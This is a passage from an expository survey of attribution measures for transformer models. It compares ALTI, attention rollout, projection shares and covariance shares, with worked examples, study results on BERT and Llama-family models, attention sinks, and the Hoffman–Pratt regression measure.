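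*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that changing the architecture had less effect in models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The researchers gave each model a separate, protected channel for its answer, but the outlier formed again inside that channel. If outliers are useful to the model, discounting them could hide important contributions.

### Multiplying scores through the layers

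ALTI's shares describe one layer, but after the first layer each token's vector is already a mixture of several input tokens. To trace the mixture back, Ferrando and colleagues put each layer's shares into a matrix C, in which row i lists how much each token contributed to token i. They then multiplied the matrices of all the layers:

R = C_L · … · C₂ · C₁

Suppose a text has two tokens. In layer 1, token 1's new vector comes 80% from token 1 and 20% from token 2, and token 2's comes 30% from token 1 and 70% from token 2. In layer 2, token 1's new vector comes 70% from token 1's layer-1 vector and 30% from token 2's. Input token 2's share of token 1's final vector is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. Multiplying the two layers' matrices of shares gives this same sum over every route by which token 2 can reach that vector.

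Clipping keeps every share non-negative, and every row adds to 1, so the product also has non-negative shares and rows that add to 1. If shares could be negative, two consecutive opposing steps would multiply to a positive share, and the values could grow from layer to layer.

The procedure comes from attention rollout, which averages attention weights with an equal share for the residual connection and then multiplies them in the same way. The procedure assumes that a token supplying 20% of a vector also supplies 20% of whatever that vector passes on. But a later head may read only directions in which that token's part is zero. The feed-forward layers, which ALTI leaves out, can also change the proportions. In their 2024 primer, Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge criticism of rollout's simplistic assumptions and point to newer methods that try to expand the whole sum in terms of the input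 tokens.

Rollout has another difficulty in models where each position can use only itself and earlier tokens, as in most current language models. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) counted the routes to the final position through a 28-layer model of this kind. There are 28 routes from the token just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If all connections were equally strong, rollout would therefore strongly favour early tokens.

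Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens in prompts to four models and measured the effect on the answer. Rollout's scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.37 with these effects, while scores based on only the strongest route from each token had correlations of 0.52 to 0.68. The study multiplied attention weights and did not test ALTI. ALTI's scores are less even than attention weights, so differences in the number of routes from each token may distort its results less. These differences don't occur in BERT, where every token can attend to every other and all tokens have equally many routes.

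### Results on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing or keeping the input tokens it ranked highest. They used three sets of reviews and a task in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They compared it with methods including GlobEnc, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues developed at about the same time (*GlobEnc*, 2022), and integrated gradients. Like ALTI, GlobEnc multiplies scores through the layers, but its scores are lengths, measured after both of the layer normalisations in each BERT layer. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

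The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains longer reviews.

| Model and dataset | ALTI | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.074 / 0.270 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.269 / 0.057 | 0.161 / 0.119 | 0.223 / 0.074 | 0.076 / 0.179 |
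| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.332 / 0.034 | 0.240 / 0.072 | 0.295 / 0.048 | 0.152 / 0.147 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.090 / 0.185 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.266 / 0.050 | 0.154 / 0.086 | 0.200 / 0.084 | 0.077 / 0.197 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.304 / 0.039 | 0.252 / 0.066 | 0.275 / 0.055 | 0.183 / 0.089 |

ALTI had the best comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the best or equal best sufficiency. For BERT on Yelp reviews, the paper gives ALTI's comprehensiveness as 0.255 in one table and 0.221 in another, but both are well above the next-best score of 0.118. ALTI's rankings also agreed more closely than gradient-based ones across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. But ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the network, so it can't show which tokens favour one class over another.

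Modarressi and colleagues had evaluated GlobEnc differently, by its rank correlation with gradient-based scores for the same tokens. The correlation was 0.77 on SST-2, compared with −0.11 for multiplied attention weights. But this was a modest standard, because the same kind of gradient score had a comprehensiveness of only 0.199 for BERT in ALTI's tests on SST-2.

In a separate comparison, ALTI gained more from measuring nearness instead of length than from replacing the L2 norm with L1. For BERT on SST-2, its comprehensiveness was 0.317 with the L1 norm, 0.300 with the L2 norm, and 0.134 with plain lengths. The L1 norm brought a larger gain in RoBERTa and DistilBERT, about 0.04 on the same dataset, but switching from length to nearness still accounted for most of the improvement.

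The figure for plain lengths probably understates how well length performs, however, because it includes only the first of the two layer normalisations. Modarressi and colleagues had found that this version's correlation with the gradient scores on SST-2 was −0.21, against 0.73 with no normalisation and 0.77 with both. The researchers suspect that including only one normalisation leaves a distortion that the other would partly cancel, because the two have outlier weights that oppose each other. GlobEnc's 0.174 is therefore a fairer figure for length, and ALTI still clearly beats it. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference.

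### Later use in language models

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models that generate text. ALTI-Logit, the extended version, first calculates how much each token's vector at each layer adds to the score of the predicted word. It then uses ALTI's multiplied shares to divide these amounts among the input tokens. In the paper's example, two vectors add 10 and 4 to the score of the word "time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6. These amounts can be negative, which restores some of the information about opposing contributions that clipping removes.

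"Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions" tested whether ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the words that determine a grammatical choice, such as the subject that makes a verb singular. ALTI-Logit did this more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. Using ALTI's shares helped most when the deciding word was far from the predicted word.

ALTI-Logit's advantage did not carry over to newer models. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found that the earlier benchmark had sometimes marked the wrong subject, and they built a corrected one with 29,000 examples. They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the subject. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 and AttnLRP, a method that passes the prediction score backwards through the network by fixed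 rules, scored 0.63. On Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit scored 0.62 and AttnLRP scored 0.81.

Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave a large share to the begin-of-text token as well as to the subject. The researchers did not test whether this was connected to the massive activations that often occur at the start token.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, kept ALTI's score but dropped the multiplication. Their algorithm starts from the final state, keeps every contribution whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeats this for the vectors those contributions came from. In GPT-2 Small, it found most of the attention heads that earlier work had identified by swapping activations between prompts. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated version of the swapping method took 8 minutes. Feed-forward layers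 generally scored higher than single heads, which Ferrando and Voita attribute to scoring each feed-forward layer as a whole. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the algorithm to multilingual models, notes that the algorithm tends to find larger and more generic sets of components than swapping does.

The strongest evidence against nearness as a measure comes from *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper used a similar search to select a small part of each network, set all other contributions to zero, and compared the resulting word probabilities with the full model's. Selecting by length, in either the L1 or L2 norm, consistently reproduced the probabilities better than selecting by a version of ALTI's score or by cosine. With L1 lengths, about 0.1% of the contributions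 were enough to recover the most likely next word.

This result doesn't contradict the BERT results, because the two tests favor different measures. Ferrando and colleagues ranked input tokens after multiplying contributions through all the layers, while Kervadec and colleagues rebuilt the network's states from selected contributions, a task that suits a measure of displacement. Clipping may also have lowered ALTI's score, because all the contributions it sets to zero tie for last place, including long ones needed to cancel others.

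## Projection onto the summed output

ALTI gives zero to every contribution that opposes the output, so its shares can't show how strong the opposition was. Projection keeps the sign. The projection share of a contribution v is its dot product with the summed output o, divided by the squared length of o:

share(v) = v·o / |o|²

This is how far v reaches along the direction of o, as a fraction of the length of o. A share of 0.5 means that v goes half of the way, and a negative share means that it goes backwards. The shares add to 1 without any clipping or rescaling, because dot products add:

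v₁·o + … + vₙ·o = (v₁ + … + vₙ)·o = o·o = |o|²

In the running example, o = (2, 4) and |o|² = 20:

| Contribution | Dot product with o | Share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 1) | 16 | 0.8 | (4.4, −2.2) |
| b = (−5, 1) | −6 | −0.3 | (−4.4, 2.2) |
| c = (1, 2) | 10 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |

The remainder is what is left of a contribution after subtracting its share of o. It is perpendicular to o, and the remainders add to zero because the shares add up to o. Leaving the remainders out makes sense when measuring how much of o each contribution supplies, but they cancel only while all the contributions are present. Removing a leaves b's remainder uncancelled and moves the state by 6.08, although a's share of the length of o is only 3.58. The output also gets longer, since o − a = (−4, 3) has length 5.

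The share predicts how small changes in a contribution affect the output's length. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the rate at which this length changes when one contribution is rescaled, in *RACE*, a method for ranking neurons. With shares of 0.8 for a and −0.3 for b, lengthening a by 1% lengthens o by 0.8%, and lengthening b by 1% shortens o by 0.3%.

### Attention weight, relative length and cosine

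For a token in an attention head, the contribution is an attention weight α times a projected value vector ṽ, and the share splits into three factors:

share = α × (|ṽ| / |o|) × cos(ṽ, o)

Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.5, and its projected value vector is twice as long as o and has a cosine of 0.3 with it. The token's share is 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. With a cosine of −0.3, the share would be −0.3.

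Mickus and colleagues proposed this formula in 2022 and used it to compare the kinds of layer in BERT. They wanted a measure that depends on both direction and relative length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone proposed it for tokens in 2026, under the name contribution weights. They define one version that divides a single head's output among tokens, and another that divides the whole attention layer's output among all pairs of head and token. In the second version, a head that writes little to the layer's output gets a small total weight.

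The cosine varies widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a projected value vector and the layer's output averaged about 0.012, so the vectors pointed against the output almost as much as along it.

### Regrouping

Merging a and b gives (1, 2), whose share is 0.5, the sum of their separate shares, 0.8 and −0.3. The share of c stays at 0.5. Shares add in this way because of the same rule that makes them total 1, and neither length nor ALTI has this property. A researcher can therefore compute shares for single tokens and add them to get shares for heads, as long as every share refers to the same o.

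However, only the group's total share stays the same regardless of how the group is divided. Splitting c into (101, 2) and (−100, 0), as in the earlier example for length, gives parts with shares of 10.5 and −10. Large shares with opposite signs may therefore reflect how someone divided the sum more than anything the network does.

### The share as a Shapley value

One justification for the projection share's equal split of the cross terms is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Each member is credited with the amount it adds on joining the group, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

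Let a set of contributions be worth the squared length of its sum. If v joins a set whose sum is s, the gain is

|s + v|² − |s|² = |v|² + 2 v·s

Every other contribution comes before v in exactly half of the orders, so s is on average (o − v)/2. The average gain is therefore

|v|² + v·(o − v) = v·o

Dividing by |o|² gives the projection share. There is also a shortcut. The gain changes in proportion to s, so the average over all orders equals the average of two cases, joining first (s = 0) and joining last (s = o − v):

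| Contribution | Gain if first | Gain if last | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 37 | −5 | 16 | 0.8 |
| b | 26 | −38 | −6 | −0.3 |
| c | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a group's worth among its members that meets four conditions. The amounts add up to the group's worth, members with identical effects get equal amounts, a member that never changes the worth gets nothing, and the amounts for a linear combination of two games are the same linear combination of the amounts for each game. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't determine what a set of contributions should be worth.

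One objection to squared length is that it values b alone at 26, more than the 20 for all three vectors together. One could instead value a set by how much closer its sum s is to o than the zero vector is, measured in squared distance as |o|² − |o − s|². Each vector's average gain stays the same, but its gains from joining first and last are swapped. For example, a now gains −5 if it joins first and 37 if it joins last, and its average is still 16.

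Other definitions of worth change the Shapley value. If the coefficients are refit for each set of contributions, the set's worth becomes an R² and the Shapley value becomes the dominance weight. Even using length instead of squared length makes a difference. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2018) gives an example that, in terms of vectors, has three perpendicular contributions with lengths 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley value of the shortest is 0.45, but it rises to 0.57 if the other two are merged.

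Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved the matching theorem for variances while studying how to divide the risk of an investment portfolio among its assets. If the value of a set of assets is the variance of its total return, each asset's Shapley value is its covariance with the return of the whole portfolio. This holds for any distribution with finite variances. It also avoids the usual obstacle to Shapley values, which is that there are soon too many orders to compute. Ten assets can join in 3,628,800 orders, while the covariances need only a 10 × 10 table.

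The theorem allows negative values. If one asset always returns −2 times what another does, and their variances are 4 and 1, then the variance of the total is 1 and the Shapley values are 2 and −1. The negative value makes sense in finance because the second asset offsets some of the risk of the first. Negative shares are more controversial in statistics, where they are the main objection to the related Hoffman–Pratt measure.

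### What BERT's vectors consist of

Mickus and colleagues divided each of BERT's vectors into four terms. The input term comes from the embedding, and the attention and feed-forward terms contain what those two kinds of layer have added. The fourth term contains the learned biases and the means that layer normalisation subtracts. They measured each term's share of the vector on 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

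The input term dominated at first but had fallen to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention term did not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term was 0.4 or more in most. The constants were the largest term at layer 11 and supplied up to 0.23 of the final vector, which is a lot for a term that differs between tokens only through the means and divisors of the normalisation. Some of the gap between the attention and feed-forward terms may arise because a feed-forward output passes through one fewer normalisation than the attention output of the same layer.

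The input and constant terms had much smaller shares in two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one for recognising names and one for answering questions.

The researchers also tested what each term was good for. They hid words, kept only some of the four terms of the final vector, and let BERT's own output matrix guess the hidden word:

| Terms kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| all four | 57.3 |
| all except input | 57.2 |
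| all except attention | 49.4 |
| all except feed-forward | 35.2 |
| all except constants | 32.5 |
| attention only | 39.6 |
| feed-forward only | 1.4 |
| feed-forward and constants | 48.8 |

The input term's small share is consistent with its small effect. The feed-forward term is harder to assess because it is nearly useless alone but very useful together with the constants. A newly trained classifier reached 53.8% from the feed-forward term alone, so the information is there, but BERT's output matrix can't extract it without the constants. A share describes only one term at a time, so it can't show this dependence.

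The ranking of the terms also depended on the task. A classifier was better at telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word when it used the attention term (66.7%) than when it used the feed-forward term (64.6%) or the full vector (66.0%).

Mickus and Vázquez (2023, *Why bother with geometry?*) questioned how far such measurements generalise. They trained six translation models, three of them on the same Russian–English data with different random starting weights, and tracked the relative length and cosine of each term through training. The product of the two is the projection share. Changes in relative length and cosine often correlated with changes in translation quality over the whole test set, but much less so for single sentences. The correlation also varied between runs. For the cosine of the constant term, the rank correlation with one quality score was 0.10 in one Russian–English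 run and 0.41 in another. The three Russian–English runs often differed from each other as much as models trained on different languages did.

This is a good reason not to treat BERT's shares as facts about transformers in general. It is weaker evidence against using the share to describe one model, because the arithmetic is exact for each model and two training runs need not produce the same division of work.

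### Removal tests on four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the share finds the tokens that a model needs. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones, using four measures:

- the attention weight, α
- the attention weight times the length of the projected value vector, α|ṽ|
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output, α|ṽ| / |o|
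- the absolute value of the projection share in the layer's output

They then removed increasing fractions of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens and measured the rise in perplexity. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The texts, each at most 512 tokens long, came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

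On GSM8K, the projection share did best at finding both important and unimportant tokens, in all four models and at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst. The results on FineWeb-Edu were similar, except that attention weights behaved differently in DeepSeek-7B when only a few of the top tokens were removed.

Including the length of the value vector helped, and including the cosine helped most. Dividing by the length of the output made little difference, which is unsurprising because all contributions at one position have the same divisor. The division changes how much each position counts in the average but can't change the order of contributions within a position.

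The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on knowledge and reading benchmarks while removing low-scoring tokens. The benchmarks included MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns). When they scored tokens by projection share, they could remove more of them before accuracy fell below its normal level than when they used the other measures.

Ranking tokens across all layers at once, rather than within each layer, made the results erratic in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The projection share still did best in most conditions, but by a smaller margin.

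These tests support using the cosine in addition to length, but they don't test the projection share exactly as defined. The ranking used absolute values, so a token that strongly opposed the output counted as much as one that strongly supported it. Unlike the signed shares, absolute values don't always add to 1, and merging contributions can change their combined score. In the running example, the absolute values add to 1.6, and merging a and b lowers their combined score from 1.1 to 0.5.

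The comparison also left out distance-based measures such as ALTI. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that distances don't distinguish support from opposition and that no principled rule turns them into shares of a total. The first point is partly right, since ALTI scores both a and b as zero. But ALTI had clearly outperformed lengths on BERT, so it was the obvious alternative to include.

The main test also excluded attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive much attention although they carry little meaning. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left out every token whose cosine with the begin-of-text token exceeded 0.95, because removing such tokens damages a model so badly that it hides the effect of removing others. In a separate test that included the sinks, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the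 highest projection share led to a gradual decline. The researchers count this against attention weights, since the sinks carry little meaning. But attention weights scored higher on comprehensiveness, which increases with the damage done. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed low-ranked tokens, because most of the measures had ranked some of its sinks near the bottom. The projection share is therefore better at finding tokens whose content matters, but these don't include all the tokens a model needs.

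### Which factor varies most

To see which of the three factors drives the share, Cunningham and Muça Cirone took contributions from Llama 3.1 8B and tried to reproduce the shares from one factor, or from the product of two, multiplied by a fitted constant. The table gives R² on FineWeb-Edu:

| Factors used | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
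| cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, the attention weight alone accounts for less than half of the variance in the shares. Adding the cosine raises this to 83%, while adding the length instead raises it only to 58%. For the first token, the attention weight accounts for almost none of the variance, while length and cosine together account for 73%. The results on GSM8K were nearly the same.

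The share is the product of all three factors, so using all of them would give an R² of 1 by definition. The table therefore shows what a researcher loses by leaving a factor out, but it can't show that the share is the right quantity. Ranking by attention weights looks poor, even among tokens that aren't sinks. Length adds less here than it did in BERT, where the heavily attended special tokens had the shortest vectors. The first token plays a similar role in Llama, and the right-hand column excludes it.

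### Attention sinks as opponents

The first token received 71% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over heads, layers and positions, but its share of the output was only 14%. The usual explanation is that its value vector is very short. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), for example, treats the value of this token, the attention sink, as zero. A head's output is then the weighted average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by the fraction of attention that doesn't go to the sink, so attention to the sink scales the output down.

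Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the sink also opposes the other tokens, because its value vector has a negative cosine with theirs. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found the same geometry in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as those of other tokens in the same head, and its median cosine with them was between −0.1 and −0.2. The median cosine among the other tokens was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma.

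The two explanations are compatible, since a sink can shrink a head's output both by taking attention from other tokens and by adding a vector that opposes theirs. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 1, the weighted average of the other value vectors has length 4, and their cosine is −0.2. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the other tokens contribute 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 along the direction of their average, and the sink contributes 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 along the same direction. The loss of attention reduces 4 to 0.4, and the opposition reduces 0.4 to 0.22. If the sink gets only 50%, the contributions are 2 and −0.1, so the opposition is significant only in heads where the sink's share of attention has already made the output small.

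The sink's vector can oppose the other tokens' vectors without opposing the summed output. With 90% of the attention on the sink, most of the output is the sink's own vector, and the sink's projection share is 0.89. This may be why its average share in Llama 3.1 8B is positive. In a smaller, one-billion-parameter Llama model, accounting for direction raised the sink's share to 0.24, from 0.15 when the researchers weighted attention by length alone. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in about 60% of heads in Llama 3.2 1B, the first token most often supplied the longest single contribution, despite its short value vector.

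Cunningham and Muça Cirone give three pieces of evidence that the opposition has a function. In one test, they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the model uses it. However, shrinking the vector shrinks its components in every direction, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the opposing part from the rest.

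They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention. They take this as a sign of opposition, and approximate the length of the output as

|o| ≈ √(α²|s|² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the attention on the sink, s is the sink's vector, κ is the typical length of the other tokens' weighted average, and γ is the dot product of that average with s. With the numbers from the example, the shortest output has a length of 0.91 and occurs at α = 0.90, while full attention gives a length of 1. But the formula has a minimum below full attention even if the sink is perpendicular to the other tokens. In that case the shortest output has a length of 0.97, at α = 0.94. The position of the minimum is therefore weak evidence for opposition.

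The third piece of evidence concerns drift, the noticeable push that many tiny attention weights can add up to when the other tokens' vectors lean in a common direction. The sink might cancel this push. Cunningham and Muça Cirone drew a cone around the common direction that contained 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. The shortest head outputs lay outside this cone, and moved inside it when the sink's vector was set to zero. That move was almost bound to happen, since without the sink the output is a weighted average of vectors that mostly lie in the cone. The result confirms that the sink keeps weak outputs away from the common direction, but does not show whether this helps the model.

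A test of direction alone would change where a vector points but keep its length. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a test close to this, in models that handle several kinds of media. The researchers rotated the heads' outputs towards the direction of the sink's value vector without changing their lengths, and performance consistently improved. This suggests that the sink's direction matters, at least in those models.

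Sinks among image tokens look more passive. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in vision-language models with full attention, image sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the output. Removing that contribution barely changed the output's direction, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.98. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

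### Ranking single neurons

Projection also works for units smaller than a head. An MLP's output is the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Each contribution is the neuron's fixed output vector multiplied by its activation, a number that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues score each neuron by projecting its contribution onto the direction of the MLP's output. This score equals the projection share times |o|, so the scores in one MLP add up to the length of its output instead of 1. They score the coordinates that enter an attention layer's output matrix in the same way.

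To find the neurons that matter for a subject, Wang and colleagues average a neuron's scores over many tokens and subtract a margin that grows with their variability. A neuron ranks high only if it supports the output consistently. They tested the ranking on Qwen3-4B by scoring neurons on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, and setting the activations of the top five MLP neurons in each layer to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent on MBPP+, on HumanEval+ (also programming), on MATH-500 (mathematics) and on MMLU-Redux (general knowledge):

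| Neurons chosen by | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none removed | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| projection, with margin | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
| average projection | 75.1 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 81.3 |
| average activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| most negative projection, with margin | 75.1 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 81.6 |
| gradient times activation | 10.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 15.3 |

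Removing the neurons chosen by projection hurt programming and little else, while removing those chosen by the gradient method hurt performance on everything. But average activation, which ignores the output vector, did almost as well as projection on HumanEval+. Removing projection's neurons also reduced accuracy to zero on HumanEval+ but by only eight points on the test used to choose them, so they may serve something specific to HumanEval+, such as its answer format, more than programming in general.

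These experiments provide some evidence that the sign of a neuron's score matters, which the tests on tokens could not. In the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1, Wang and colleagues scored neurons on mathematics problems and excluded those that also ranked high on Wikipedia text. Removing the top 1% of MLP neurons with positive scores lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.4% to 56.8%, while removing the 1% with the most negative scores raised it to 92.4%. The two groups' scores may also differ in magnitude, so sign might not fully explain the results.

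The method worked poorly for attention layers. Removing the top 1% of attention units from the same model left accuracy on MATH-500 almost unchanged, at 85.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention units serve many subjects, so excluding those active on Wikipedia text also excludes many of the units used for mathematics. In Qwen3-4B, 26% of the top attention units were the same for mathematics, programming and Wikipedia text, compared with 8.5% of the top MLP neurons.

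The main practical advantage of projection is that it takes little computation. Scoring neurons this way added 0.63 times the computation of running the model, while the two gradient methods added about 144 times. The scores tend to be higher in later layers, however, so Wang and colleagues ranked neurons only within each layer. Dividing each score by |o| once more would turn it into a share of the layer's output and correct for longer output vectors, but shares from different layers still couldn't be compared directly.

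## Share of covariance across many inputs

The projection share describes one state at a time. Researchers can apply the same formula to each vector's deviation from its dataset average to find which contributions make the states vary across texts.

Suppose a number y, such as one coordinate of the state, is the sum of the numbers x₁ to xₙ on every input. The covariance share of xᵢ is

share(xᵢ) = Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

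The covariances of x₁ to xₙ with y add up to the covariance of y with itself, which is the variance of y, so the shares add to 1. For whole vectors the formula becomes

share(v) = trace Cov(v, o) / trace Cov(o)

Cov(v, o) is a table of the covariances between each coordinate of v and each coordinate of o, and Cov(o) is the same table for o with itself. The trace adds the diagonal entries, where the two coordinates have the same index.

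Like projection shares, covariance shares can be negative, and merging contributions adds their shares. They are also Shapley values, here for dividing a variance. If the contributions cancel so that the total never varies, each one's covariance with the total is zero, as Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show, and the shares are undefined.

### What centring removes

Subtracting the averages removes everything that stays the same across inputs. Suppose a contribution k is (4, 0) on every input, and v is (0, 2) on half of the inputs and (0, −2) on the other half. The state o is then (4, 2) or (4, −2), and its squared length is always 20. The projection share of k is 16/20, or 0.8, on every input, but its covariance share is 0. The projection share of v is 0.2 on every input, and its covariance share is 1.

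An exact formula connects the two measures. Averaging v·o and |o|² over all inputs before dividing gives a pooled projection share, and

pooled projection share = w × covariance share + (1 − w) × projection share of the averages

Here w is the fraction of o's average squared length that comes from variation, and the last term compares the average of v with the average of o. In the example, w is 4/20 = 0.2, so the pooled share of k is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

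Whether the constant part matters depends on the component. The constant term in BERT's vectors would have a covariance share near zero, although BERT guesses hidden words much less accurately without it. By contrast, the last MLP of Mistral 7B was useful because its output varied between tokens. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of what makes transformers compressible, Salfati (2026) found that removing this output raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing it with its average raised perplexity even more, by 4.51.

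Statisticians make a similar distinction. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a review of importance measures, describes how Achen separated level importance, a predictor's coefficient times its mean, from dispersion importance, which concerns variation. Achen thought questions about dispersion were usually not the interesting ones.

A head's covariance share also depends on the choice of texts. If a head responds only to the language of a text, its output hardly varies over an English dataset, so its share is close to zero there, but its share may be large in a dataset of ten languages. In models where tokens can't attend to later ones, the begin-of-text token has the same vector in every text, so its contribution to a head varies only with its attention weight.

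### The Hoffman–Pratt measure

The covariance share is much older than transformers. In linear regression, a researcher predicts y from several predictors by choosing coefficients b₁ to bₚ that make the squared errors as small as possible. The standardised coefficient βⱼ is bⱼ times the standard deviation of xⱼ, divided by that of y. The Hoffman–Pratt measure multiplies it by rⱼ, the correlation between xⱼ and y. Writing sd for standard deviation,

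βⱼrⱼ = [bⱼ sd(xⱼ) / sd(y)] × [Cov(xⱼ, y) / (sd(xⱼ) sd(y))] = Cov(bⱼxⱼ, y) / Var(y)

This is the covariance share of bⱼxⱼ, the amount that predictor j adds to the prediction. In a network, the contributions sum exactly to the total and every coefficient is 1, so the two measures are identical.

In regression, the values add up to R² instead of 1 because the predictors leave some of the variance unexplained. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* calls the quantity the product measure and proves that the values add up to R² when the coefficients are fitted by least squares and evaluated on the same data. The proof depends on both conditions. A network's contributions need no fitting, so their shares add up to 1 on any dataset.

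Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*, explain the measure geometrically. For each predictor, they treat the values of bⱼxⱼ over all N observations as a vector with one coordinate per observation. These vectors add up to the vector of predictions, and each predictor's importance is its projection share of that total.

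### Pratt's axioms and the objections to them

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, studied how clinicians turn test scores, symptoms and biographical data into a judgment about a patient. Hoffman proposed this product as a simple way to divide R² among correlated pieces of information. Ward criticised the proposal in the same journal in 1962, and Hoffman replied in the same volume. Darlington (1968) and Bring (1996) rejected the measure. The most common complaint was that it can be negative.

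In 1987 Pratt defended the measure with a set of axioms and proved that no other measure satisfies them all. Grömping's review discusses five:

- Importance depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the variables.
- Changing the units or the zero point of one variable changes nothing.
- Adding a variable that is pure noise to a group of predictors does not change the group's importance relative to the others.
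- If m + n equally correlated variables with equal effects are combined into two sums, one of m variables and one of n, the importance of the two sums is in the ratio m to n.
- Replacing a group of predictors with an equivalent set of linear combinations does not change the group's importance relative to the others.

Nearly all measures satisfy the first three axioms, while only the Hoffman–Pratt measure satisfies the last two. Grömping rejects both of these.

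Suppose ten variables each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other, and one sum contains seven of them while another contains the remaining three. The variances of the two sums are 28 and 6, and their covariance is 10.5, so the variance of the total is 28 + 6 + 21 = 55. The sums' covariances with the total are 38.5 and 16.5, so their shares are exactly 70% and 30%. Grömping finds this ratio plausible only if the variables are uncorrelated. Otherwise the two sums are correlated, and Grömping thinks that correlation should affect the division.

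This objection is reasonable if a researcher has only the two sums. It is weaker for a network, where the researcher knows all ten contributions and chooses how to group them. If ten equivalent heads should each get a tenth, a group of seven should get 70%.

Grömping objects to the last axiom because new combinations of variables have new covariances with the variables outside the group, so the group's share may reasonably change. But attention heads give a practical reason to want the axiom. Multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix, and its output matrix by the inverse, mixes the coordinates between the two matrices but leaves the head's output, and therefore its covariance share, unchanged. A measure that treats those coordinates as separate members of the group could give the head a different share after this change.

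*In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) replies that Grömping's criticism has several flaws. It argues that, of the measures in the review, only Pratt's has both a theoretical definition of importance and a simple method of estimation and inference. Grömping had already conceded part of this by writing that none of the measures has a convincing theoretical basis.

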